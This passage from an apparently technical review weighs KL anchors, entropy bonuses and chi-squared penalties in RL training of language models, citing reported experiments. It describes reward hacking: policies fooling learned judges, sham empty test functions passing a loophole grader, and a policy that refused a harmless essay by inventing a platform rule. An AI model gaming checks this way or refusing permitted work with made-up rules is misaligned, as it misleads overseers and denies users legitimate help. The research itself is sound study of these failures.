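| Does it limit actions that are rare under π0 but very harmful? | Only if the estimate includes the harm | Yes, whatever the proxy reward | Only by luck |
| Does it survive repeated training and delegation? | It has no need to | It must | There is no reason it should |

**Accuracy of the proxy.** Suppose the running example's proxy is right about the first two actions and may overrate the third. The β that gives the highest average true reward is about 4.7 if the third action is truly worth 0, about 1.2 if it is worth 1, and about 0.39 if it is worth 1.5. If the third action is worth 2 or more, the best β is zero. At a true worth of 2, the proxy still overrates the action by 3, but the penalty no longer helps because the right action already has the highest proxy reward.

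The better-maximization view predicts that pattern. If some penalty still raised true performance under a perfect reward, that would be evidence for the training-aid view, although the grid experiment shows that a useful aid can fade out before training ends. Supporters of restraint can accept either result, because their dispute with the better-maximization view is about proxies whose accuracy nobody can confirm.

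To test whether a KL anchor only substitutes for an explicit estimate of reward error, a researcher could train the same model in four ways: with no protection, with the anchor, with a reward corrected for its estimated errors, and with both. If the correction alone does as well as both together, the anchor was only a substitute for it. If the anchor still adds something, the result is harder to interpret, because the estimate may have been poor. Repeating the four runs with the true reward would help distinguish the explanations. If the anchor still improves true performance, it is aiding training. If it helps only with the proxy, it is compensating for errors that the estimate missed.

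**Strength beyond what performance warrants.** This test concerns the developer's conduct more than the system's. Suppose the third action is truly worth 1 and the developer knows it. The reference policy averages 1.09, the best β raises this to 1.15, and β = 5 raises it only to 1.11. A developer who still chose 5 would give up about 70% of the available improvement, which is clearly restraint. Most developers don't know the best β and will sometimes overshoot it, so a single high setting is weak evidence of restraint.

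Average performance can almost completely hide rare and severe harms. If the reference policy takes an action once in a million times and the action does 1,000 units of harm, the average harm is 0.001. Training that makes the action 100 times likelier raises the average to 0.1, but a developer who checks 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing the action. A β chosen for good average results could be far too small to control it. On the restraint view, a regularizer should keep such an action close to its old frequency even when it scores highly on the proxy and nobody has estimated the harm. An entropy bonus seems unlikely to do this, because it rewards the policy for taking rare actions more often.

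**Repeated training and delegation.** A policy that already maximizes a well-corrected objective gains nothing from a second round of training on that objective, unless new evidence changes the correction. With a KL anchor, however, the policy can move again if the developer makes it the new reference, because this removes the penalty for the distance it has already moved. Delegation also separates the views. A maximizer of a sound objective can safely hand its task to a more powerful maximizer of the same objective, but Yudkowsky's condition rules this out for a mild system. Ortega and Braun's chooser would fail that condition, because it comes closer to perfect maximization with every extra draw, and a delegate with more computing power could make more draws.

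## Experiments with learned rewards: when a KL anchor raises true performance

Most tests that would distinguish between these views need a stand-in for the true reward. Many experiments use a gold model, which provides the training labels for a weaker proxy and later scores the policies trained against that proxy.

### The gold-model design and its first result

Gao and colleagues set the pattern with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. As training went on, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward closely followed

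gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the gold reward would peak at 1.36 when the policy was 7.4 nats from the reference, and would be back to zero at about 55 nats.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL anchor and tried several strengths. At any distance from the reference, the anchored policies had more proxy reward than the unanchored ones, but no measurable gain in gold reward. The anchor therefore improved gold reward no more than stopping an unanchored run early. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

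This finding is a problem for the better-maximization view. A policy with more proxy reward at the same distance scores higher on the penalized objective J, so the anchor improved J as expected, but the gold reward didn't rise with it. The finding doesn't support the training-aid view either, since the anchored runs reached no better policies. Limiting the distance was clearly worthwhile, but stopping early limited it just as well.

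### A judge that no tested penalty protected

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores, then trained policies to maximize the smaller judges' scores. With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually received the full 9 points from the judge used in training, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it.

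For the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues tried KL anchors with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a Llama-3.1-8B policy. All of them led to reward hacking similar to that of the unpenalized run. (Reward hacking means earning proxy reward in ways the designers didn't want.)

The KL weights are smaller than they look because the training method, GRPO, compares each reply with others sampled for the same prompt and divides the difference by the spread of their scores. A reply that scores one standard deviation above the rest can therefore offset the penalty for about 1/β nats of departure from the reference model. At the heaviest weight tested, that is 10 nats, enough to make a reply about 22,000 times likelier. The division also weakens the anchor if the policy's replies become more alike, because a tenth of a point then counts for as much as a whole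 point did before. The experiment is therefore good evidence that anchors of this strength don't correct a learned judge's errors, but it doesn't show whether a much heavier one would have worked, or how much the policy would still have learned with it.

The same experiments show how hard it is to estimate a judge's reliability in advance. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on held-out replies, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the judges that reasoned in writing before scoring had almost identical results:

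| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, scores directly with a written rubric | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasons first, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |

A designer who used held-out agreement to decide how much to optimize would have trusted the wrong judges. This is a problem for any correction estimated from familiar replies, and for proposals like Gillen's that use the same kind of measurement to cap optimization.

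The last row is less encouraging than it looks. Liu and colleagues read the replies of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against this judge and found that it refused harmless requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays, invented the text of the policy, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the reply a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the trick, but this did not work. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

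Anyone who saw only the gold scores would have concluded that this judge had solved overoptimization. The same doubt applies to every experiment in which the "true" reward is a model, because a rising gold score can come from better replies or from tricks that also work on the gold judge. A falling gold score is somewhat safer evidence, since a capable judge would have to make an unusual error to give lower scores to improving replies. The evidence that the KL anchors failed is therefore more trustworthy than evidence of success would have been. Liu and colleagues used no anchor in the runs that produced the refusals, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented them.

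### Where the anchor helped, and where it didn't

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a simple rule can check the final answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with two rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward came from a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the reply from 1 to 5. In both cases, they measured accuracy with the rule.

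| Reward used in training | Model size | Untrained accuracy | No penalty | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The smaller model's tricks included large numbers of brackets and made-up formatting tags. When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model's accuracy was more than 50 points higher with the penalty than without it. When the rule supplied the reward, the penalty made no difference. For the smaller model, the penalty raised accuracy by only 3.5 points with the judge, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered it by 8 points with the rule.

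The better-maximization view predicts this pattern, in which the penalty helps only when the reward is inaccurate. The pattern counts against the training-aid view, at least for KL anchors on this task, because an aid to learning should also have helped when the model was trained with the rule. Supporters of restraint can point out that the anchor worked even though nobody had listed brackets and tags as possible errors. But even with the anchor, the model trained with the judge was about 17 points less accurate than the one trained with the rule.

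Ackermann and colleagues also compared methods on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. They tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped every run early. The figures below are the share of replies that a judge preferred to reference replies.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
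| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Here a tuned anchor beat early stopping alone at every size, contrary to what Gao and colleagues had found. The difference may come from the training settings, which Gao and colleagues had warned could affect the result. But GPT-4.1-nano was the final judge and had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. If it wrongly favours some kind of reply, the reward model can learn the same bias, and the replies that result will score too highly. The mathematics experiment is better evidence that an anchor corrects errors, because its measure of success does not depend on a model's ratings.

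### Stopping the hacking by stopping the learning

A KL anchor can also prevent reward hacking just by keeping the model from changing. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that had a loophole. It accepted a solution if the test function the model wrote ran without an error, so an empty test function earned as much as a correct program. They counted a reply as hacking if it used an empty test function and its program failed the real tests. The grader was not a learned reward, but it could be exploited like one, and the real tests measured success without relying on a model.

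| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% (±6.3) | 49.8% |
| KL anchor, weight 0.05 | 40.7% (±1.8) | 0% |
| KL anchor under a different prompt, weight 0.05 | 44.2% (±3.8) | 0.2% |

These results are for the system prompt used in training, which described the model as an expert programmer. Without a penalty, the hacking spread to other prompts, and reached 53.6% under one that told the model not to hack. The ordinary anchor eliminated hacking under all four prompts tested, but accuracy under each stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the anchor worked largely by blocking useful changes along with harmful ones. The gaps in accuracy are close to the variation between runs, so it is uncertain how much improvement the anchor prevented.

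Whether the anchor was stronger than performance warranted depends on what counts as performance. The unpenalized model solved slightly more problems on average, so a developer who counts only correct programs would see the anchor as restraint that hurts performance and would drop it. But about half of the unpenalized model's replies were wrong and came with a sham test, which would matter to a user who has to rely on the programs. For a developer who also counts those sham tests, keeping the anchor could be sensible.

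The anchor in the last row avoids most of the trade-off. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under the programmer prompt as before, but penalized it only for changes in its behaviour when there was no system prompt. Their explanation is that a model has a default character that affects its behaviour under every prompt, so protecting the default discourages the exploit under all of them. Training also has few chances to strengthen an exploit that the model rarely tries. A weight of 0.01 was enough to keep hacking at or below 0.7% under these prompts, and heavier weights mostly reduced accuracy. A developer who wanted only performance would therefore have good reason to use this anchor.

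The ordinary anchor had a weight of 0.05, which had not prevented hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment. One plausible reason for the difference is that the programming exploit is a single distinctive move that the untrained model never made in the evaluation, so a modest penalty could keep the policy from learning it. By contrast, a policy can learn to please a judge through many small steps. Training was also shorter, at 200 updates compared with as many as 1,200 in theirs.

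### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers move the anchor during training. After a number of steps, they make the current policy the new reference and carry on. The formula for the anchored policy shows what this should do. The first round ends at a policy proportional to π0(a) × exp(r(a)/β). The second round multiplies this by exp(r(a)/β) again, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to

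π0(a) × exp(k × r(a)/β)

This is the same policy that a single round would reach with a penalty strength of β/k. In the three-action example, two rounds with β = 1 end at (0.03, 0.02, 0.95), and so does one round with β = 0.5. If the objective were all that mattered, resetting the reference would have the same effect as weakening the anchor.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The figures are again the shares of replies that the judge preferred to reference replies.

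| Policy model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed penalty strengths tested matched the resets, and neither did lowering β during training. For the larger Qwen model, the resets made no difference.

The two procedures have the same theoretical optimum but gave quite different gold rewards, so the objective can't account for the gap. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the route it takes affects which policy it finds. This is some of the best evidence for the training-aid view, although the resets need many more training steps, which may account for some of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Within each round, once the reward had levelled off, the policy settled into a region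 where small changes to its parameters had little effect on its reward, and where the reward model agreed better with the gold judge. If they are right, the resets reduced the harm from reward errors through the course of training, not through the penalty's formula.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, move the reference only part of the way. They charge for departures from both the starting policy π0 and the current policy πₜ, with weights α and 1 − α. Because the KL divergence is an average of logarithms, the two charges combine into a single one, apart from a constant. The combined reference policy is proportional to

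π0(a)^α × πₜ(a)^(1−α)

Suppose that each update reaches its optimum and the rewards keep the same scale. The first update tilts the policy by r/β. Each later one keeps a fraction 1 − α of the existing tilt and adds another r/β, so the total approaches r/(αβ). The policy therefore converges to the optimum for a single anchor to π0 of strength αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this long-run strength is 0.005, a tenth of β. With α = 0, the tilt grows without limit, and the policy drifts towards pure maximization of the proxy.

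The experiments roughly agree. As He and colleagues lowered α, performance improved and replies grew longer. At α = 0, the replies became needlessly long and 8% of them did not end properly. A weak tie to the starting policy seems to have worked better than a strong tie or none.

After ordinary training, the model's replies beat the starting model's 80.9% of the time. Changing only the penalties, to use two KL terms, raised this to 88.4%. The full method, which also replaces the training algorithm, averaged 92.4% on three tasks, against 85.2% for the best alternative. Models judged all these comparisons. In a separate experiment with a reward model based on human preferences, the lead was much smaller on a benchmark that adjusts for length, 54.2% to 52.3%.

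He and colleagues also plotted reward against distance from the reference and reported more reward for the same distance. But they measured their own method's distance from its moving reference, which is closer to the policy than the starting model is, so part of that advantage comes from how they measured distance. The win rates, which don't have this problem, suggest that ordinary anchors to the starting policy are often stronger than is best for judged performance, though a developer who set one that way because it was standard practice wasn't really choosing restraint.

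### Penalizing steep rewards

The better-maximization view predicts that a good estimate of reward error should make the KL anchor unnecessary. Ackermann and colleagues used their explanation of the resets to build a substitute. They dropped the anchor and maximized

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient describes how the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change. Its norm is large where a slight change in the parameters changes the average reward a lot, so the penalty steers training away from steep regions. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty.

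The argument for this is that the true reward should vary gently between similar replies, so a proxy that gives two nearly identical replies very different scores must be wrong about the difference. Suppose similar replies never differ by more than 1 in true reward, but the proxy separates some of them by more than 3. A standard reward model converts a difference in reward into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, which is 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3. Ackermann and colleagues use the gap between these probabilities to derive the least that such pairs can add to the reward model's prediction error, which in this example is about 0.1 nats multiplied by the share of pairs affected.

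The new penalty did better than a tuned KL anchor throughout. On AlpacaFarm it reached 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the anchor. With the exploitable mathematics judge, the smaller model's accuracy was 41.0% with the new penalty and 24.2% with the anchor, and the larger model's was 67.8% and 55.5%.

Much of this gain seems to come from avoiding reward errors, but not all of it. When the rule supplied the reward, the penalty still raised accuracy by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. If the penalty only corrected reward errors, it should not help when the reward is already correct. The rule wasn't quite the true reward, though, because it also rewarded correct formatting, and training the small model without the penalty put too much weight on formatting. Some of the remaining gain may still come from the penalty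 making training easier.

The penalty responds only to errors that make the reward steep. A reward model that consistently overrates long replies could be wrong over a wide, flat region, and the penalty might then lead the policy into it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't observe it. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas text replies are discrete.

### Asking several reward models

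A more direct way to estimate reward error is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Suppose five models give one reply scores between 1.8 and 2.2, averaging 2, and give another reply 6, 5, 4, 3 and −3, averaging 3. A policy trained on the average would favour the second reply. A cautious designer could instead use the lowest score (1.8 versus −3) or the average minus half the variance (about 2 versus −2), both of which favour the first.

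*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both corrections with a gold reward model. The corrections almost eliminated overoptimization when the best of many sampled replies was selected. In reinforcement learning, they reduced it and gave better results than a single reward model. Adding a small KL anchor to the corrections prevented overoptimization there without lowering performance.

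This comes close to comparing no protection, an anchor, a correction, and both together. The correction provided much of the anchor's benefit, as the better-maximization view predicts, but the anchor still added some. It may have aided training or protected against errors that the five models shared.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models which did equally well on familiar replies gave quite different scores once a policy had trained against one of them, so their disagreement is informative. Ensembles beat single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text). But the paper also found that shared errors are common, and some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made the same mistake. If all five models wrongly give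 a reply 5, the variance is zero and both corrections leave the score at 5.

Supporters of restraint meant this sort of failure when they said that an estimate of uncertainty omits some of what designers worry about. An anchor can still limit the harm from a shared error if the reply it overrates is rare under the reference policy. Gold-model experiments may understate the problem, because the proxies learn from the gold model, which can make the same errors.

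### A penalty derived from measured reliability

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from a quantity that designers can estimate, which is how strongly the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the reference policy's actions. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π0) = the sum over actions a of π0(a) × (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)²

Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them p for the proxy and t for the true reward. Let c be their correlation, which has to be positive. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an error e:

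p = c × t + √(1 − c²) × e

The error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Its average under a new policy is the sum of π0(a) × (π(a)/π0(a) − 1) × e(a), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to √χ². Rearranging gives

average of t under π ≥ [average of p under π − √((1 − c²) × χ²)] / c

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the true reward, and maximizing it means maximizing the proxy minus a penalty. The penalty shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1, as a correction for reward errors should. A KL anchor with a fixed β lacks this property.

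The choice of divergence can change the result a good deal. In the three-action example, suppose the third action has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 5, and the proxy is right about the other two. The correlation is then only 0.27. The table compares two policies with the same average proxy reward, one from a KL anchor and one that maximizes the proxy minus a multiple of χ².

| Policy | Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
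|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| KL anchor, β about 1.5 | (0.74, 0.14, 0.12) | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| χ² penalty | (0.66, 0.25, 0.09) | 1.61 | 1.16 |

The policy ends up worse than the reference under the KL anchor but better under the χ² penalty. The exponential in the KL solution gives most of the extra probability to the highest-scoring action, while the χ² solution raises probabilities only in proportion to the proxy reward. Even the best β, about 4.7, brings the true reward to just 1.085.

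A χ² penalty strong enough to keep the policy near the reference raises the true reward whenever the proxy correlates positively with it, no matter which action the proxy scores wrongly. A weak penalty may not, because it lets the policy approach pure maximization of the proxy. In the example, the correlation is positive as long as the third action's true reward is above about −1.02. Below that, the correlation is negative, and even a small step toward higher proxy reward lowers the true reward.

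Laidlaw and colleagues reported that a χ² penalty reduced reward hacking better than a KL penalty in four realistic settings, including RLHF. For long tasks, their penalty compares how often each policy visits each situation, as well as what it does there. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, studied systems that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. They proved that adding a χ² term protects against overoptimization in a way that the KL term alone does not. The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy one hopes to match.

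These results favour the view that regularization is better maximization, since the penalty is derived from a stated assumption about the reward's errors rather than chosen for convenience. The assumption still needs checking against real judgements. Designers can estimate the correlation by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's replies, but the sample will almost certainly miss very rare replies, however harmful they are.

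## What happens to the regularizer when the reward can be checked

If a KL anchor works by correcting errors in the proxy, it should stop helping when a rule can tell right answers from wrong ones. Consistent with that prediction, the anchor clearly helped in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs only when a fallible judge supplied the reward. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since provided more evidence. Their developers train them largely on checked rewards, and several have removed the anchor.

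### Why some developers removed the anchor

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an openly released system for training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. It builds on GRPO but removes the KL anchor to the starting model that GRPO's standard objective includes. The stated reason is that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the starting model, whereas a model learning long reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary.

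That reason concerns how far the model moves from its starting point, and would apply equally to an imperfect reward. The team dealt with reward errors separately. Because learned reward models are prone to hacking, they used a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. How far a developer lets the model move need not depend on how much they trust the reward.

Anchoring a model to a reference conflicts with long reasoning because the penalty adds up across tokens (words or parts of words). *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common penalty strength in training with checked rewards. At that strength, scoring one standard deviation above the group average offsets the penalty for 25 nats of departure from the reference. That allows 0.25 nats per token in a 100-token reply, but only 0.0025 in a 10,000-token reply. A slight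 change of style, repeated throughout a long solution, can therefore incur a penalty larger than the reward for a correct answer.

Others have also dropped the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer. Dymetman lists it with DAPO among works that advocate dropping the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites Hu et al. (2025), who improved reasoning using rule-based rewards and no KL term. The paper calls the KL anchor a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. More recently, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement.

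DAPO's results don't show how much removing the KL term helped. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 30 with plain GRPO to 50 with the full system, but the published breakdown doesn't list the removal separately.

The system still limits how fast the policy moves. It uses clipping, which stops training from encouraging a token once its probability has risen by 28% since the latest batch of replies. Clipping doesn't limit the total distance, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could pass 1 in 100 after 19 full-sized steps. The team gave up the anchor but kept a limit on step size, as someone who valued regularization as a training aid might do.

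### How much the usual penalties restrain

When a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the anchored policy πᵦ multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). The table shows the accuracy πᵦ would reach on a question, given the reference policy's accuracy on it.

| β | Reference right 10% of the time | Reference right 0.1% of the time | Reference right once in a million |
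|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 96% | 2% |
| 0.04 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| 0.001 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

At common regularization strengths, then, the ideal anchored policy loses almost no accuracy on any question that the reference policy occasionally gets right. If a β of 0.04 limits a real model's accuracy, the cause must be either the training process or the model's inability to become accurate without changing much else.

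The value of β can also be a misleading measure of the regularizer's strength. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tested β = 1 on small models as a stress test. When the researchers also divided each reply's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, performance was about the same as with neither change, probably because the division makes rare successes count for more. If 1% of replies are correct, it increases the weight of a correct reply relative to the penalty about tenfold. A penalty with a fixed β therefore has the least relative effect on the hardest questions.

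### Removing the anchor and changing nothing else

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with β = 0.001 and again with no KL term, using three rewards. The first depended only on whether the answer was correct, the second added a bonus for shorter replies, and the third added a "self-aligned" reward, which is higher the more the question raises the probability of the model's own reply. Before training, the model averaged 41.5% on five benchmarks.

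| Reward | Accuracy with anchor | Accuracy without | Average length with anchor (tokens) | Average length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4% | 54.0% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 54.1% | 53.3% | 602 | 560 |

The anchor was slightly harmful when the reward was correctness alone. It helped slightly when the reward included the model's rating of its own reply, and removing it then made replies shorter and less accurate. This self-aligned reward favours concise replies, so the shorter, less accurate replies could be a small case of overoptimization. The better-maximization view predicts the whole pattern, but every difference in accuracy is below one percentage point, and chance differences between training runs could easily be that large.

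The anchor was also extremely weak. Han and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so the reward for a correct answer could offset the penalty for 1,000 nats of departure from the reference model, or more than one nat per token of an average reply. Because the experiment compares this weak anchor with none, we can learn little from it about a strong one.

A regularizer this weak doesn't seem to protect against a bad reward either. When Han and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on the self-aligned reward alone, apparently with the same β, its accuracy fell from 53.0% to 21.0% and its replies shrank from 765 tokens to 84.

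Researchers who cannot check the reward still use the anchor. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for signals such as their own confidence, and found that a KL weight of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse that followed in a small model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an anchor in domains where no rule could verify the answer. At higher weights, the model's written reasoning was less likely to shrink to almost nothing. The contrast with DAPO fits the better-maximization view, although both papers describe the anchor as the training-aid view does, as a way to keep training from collapsing.

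### Collapses without a penalty

A KL penalty can still be needed when the reward can be checked. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. A rule compared each answer with measurements from three-dimensional scans. Training easily collapsed without the penalty, but a coefficient of β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Their plot of the collapse shows the reward for following the answer format, not accuracy.

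At β = 0.0001, one standard deviation of reward pays for 10,000 nats. No plausible trade-off between reward and distance could explain why such a small charge matters, so this is good evidence that a KL term can aid training. The way Liao and colleagues calculated the penalty suggests a possible mechanism. Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled text, and they used a common estimate,

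ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π0(a)/π(a)

Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and training has cut that to 0.00005, so ρ is 10,000. If the model produces that token, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 pushes its probability back up about as hard as a reward one standard deviation above average would. The term could therefore stop the policy from abandoning ordinary behaviour even though it barely limits the policy's overall distance from the reference.

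The same formula complicates many experiments on KL penalties. Averaged under π, it equals KL(π‖π0), because ρ averages 1. But suppose the code differentiates the formula while treating the sampled actions as fixed. Each sample then contributes (1 − ρ) × the gradient of log π(a). Averaging under π removes the first part, because probabilities always sum to one, and leaves

−(the sum over actions a of π0(a) × the gradient of log π(a))

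This is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the ordinary divergence with the two policies swapped. The swapped divergence mostly penalizes giving up what the reference policy does, and barely depends on how rare a new behaviour was. If training raises an action's probability from one in a million to 10%, the ordinary divergence is 1.06 nats and the swapped one is 0.11. If the action starts at one in a trillion, the ordinary divergence is 2.44 nats and the swapped one is still 0.11.

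*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared implementations of the KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with β = 0.1. Those that followed the correct gradient performed better than the one that only differentiated the formula. So when a developer finds that the KL penalty hurts performance, the cause may be how it was coded.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another collapse, in models trained from scratch on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Without a KL penalty, GRPO's error rose over training, even though clipping was still in place. The penalty measured the distance from the policy that had produced the current batch of replies, not from a fixed reference. It kept the model from drifting too far while training reused that batch, but it didn't tie the finished model to any earlier behaviour.

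*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou et al., 2026) reports the largest effect. Cutting the weight of the KL term to 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 50.2% to 27.4%, below the untrained model's 37.8%. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell from 66.3% to 18.1%.

During training, the model sometimes sees the answer before it writes its reasoning and sometimes sees only the question. The KL term compares an even mixture of these two ways of writing with the model's current behaviour when it sees only the question, so it isn't a fixed anchor either. Weakening the term let the two ways of writing drift apart, and the model practised reasoning that it couldn't reproduce in a test, where it doesn't see the answer. The reward was the probability that the model gave to the reference answer, not a rule-based check. The result therefore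 shows that this training method needs its KL term, but it isn't evidence about whether a checked reward makes a fixed anchor unnecessary.

### Entropy when the answer is known

Randomness is useful when rewards can be checked. GRPO learns nothing from a group of replies that are all right or all wrong, since none is better than the rest. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 replies contains no correct answer about 72% of the time. A policy that has settled on one way of answering will rarely produce a reply that scores differently from the others.

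The DAPO team saw this settling in their early runs and called it entropy collapse. The policy's entropy fell quickly, and some groups contained nearly identical replies. They changed the clipping instead of adding an entropy bonus. The usual limit of 20% lets a token with a probability of 0.9 rise almost to certainty in one step, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Raising the upper limit to 28% let the probability of rare tokens rise more in each step, which lifted the AIME score from 36 to 38. Training could then reinforce an unusual step that led to a correct answer, without rewarding steps just for being unusual.

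That distinction matters because more randomness is not always better. *DAPO* also describes an unhealthy rise in entropy when GRPO's usual weighting failed to penalize gibberish and repetition in very long replies. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) found that entropy bonuses in control problems helped with exploration and robustness, but could lead to failure in tasks that required precise behaviour with little randomness.

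For example, suppose one path leads to a choice among 100 actions, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. On a second path, all 100 actions give 0.6. With an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, the first path has a value of 1.00 and the second has a value of 0.6 + 0.1 × log 100 = 1.06. The best policy under this objective takes the second path about 65% of the time, although it could get a reward of 1 on the first. Halving the bonus reduces that to about 3%. A long calculation resembles the first path, since at many points only one continuation is right.

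Han and colleagues tried nearly the reverse of an entropy bonus by adding a small reward for the model's confidence in its own reply. Qwen3-4B averaged 69.9% with it and 69.1% with the correctness reward alone. The gap is too small to recommend the practice, but low entropy evidently did no great harm in this experiment. How much randomness helps under a checked reward seems to depend on whether the model still has something to discover in training, as the training-aid view suggests.

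### When the check is wrong

A checked reward can still contain errors. Rules sometimes reject good answers because of how they are written. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had a language model reconsider the answers that a rule had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. The DAPO team rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can easily read. They also found that the standard setup punished replies for exceeding the length limit even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring overlong replies during training raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. In each case the researchers repaired the reward itself, which is the right fix under the better-maximization view.

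Purely random errors don't call for an anchor. Suppose the check passes a correct answer with probability u and a wrong one with probability w. A policy that is correct a fraction p of the time has an average reward of

w + (u − w) × p

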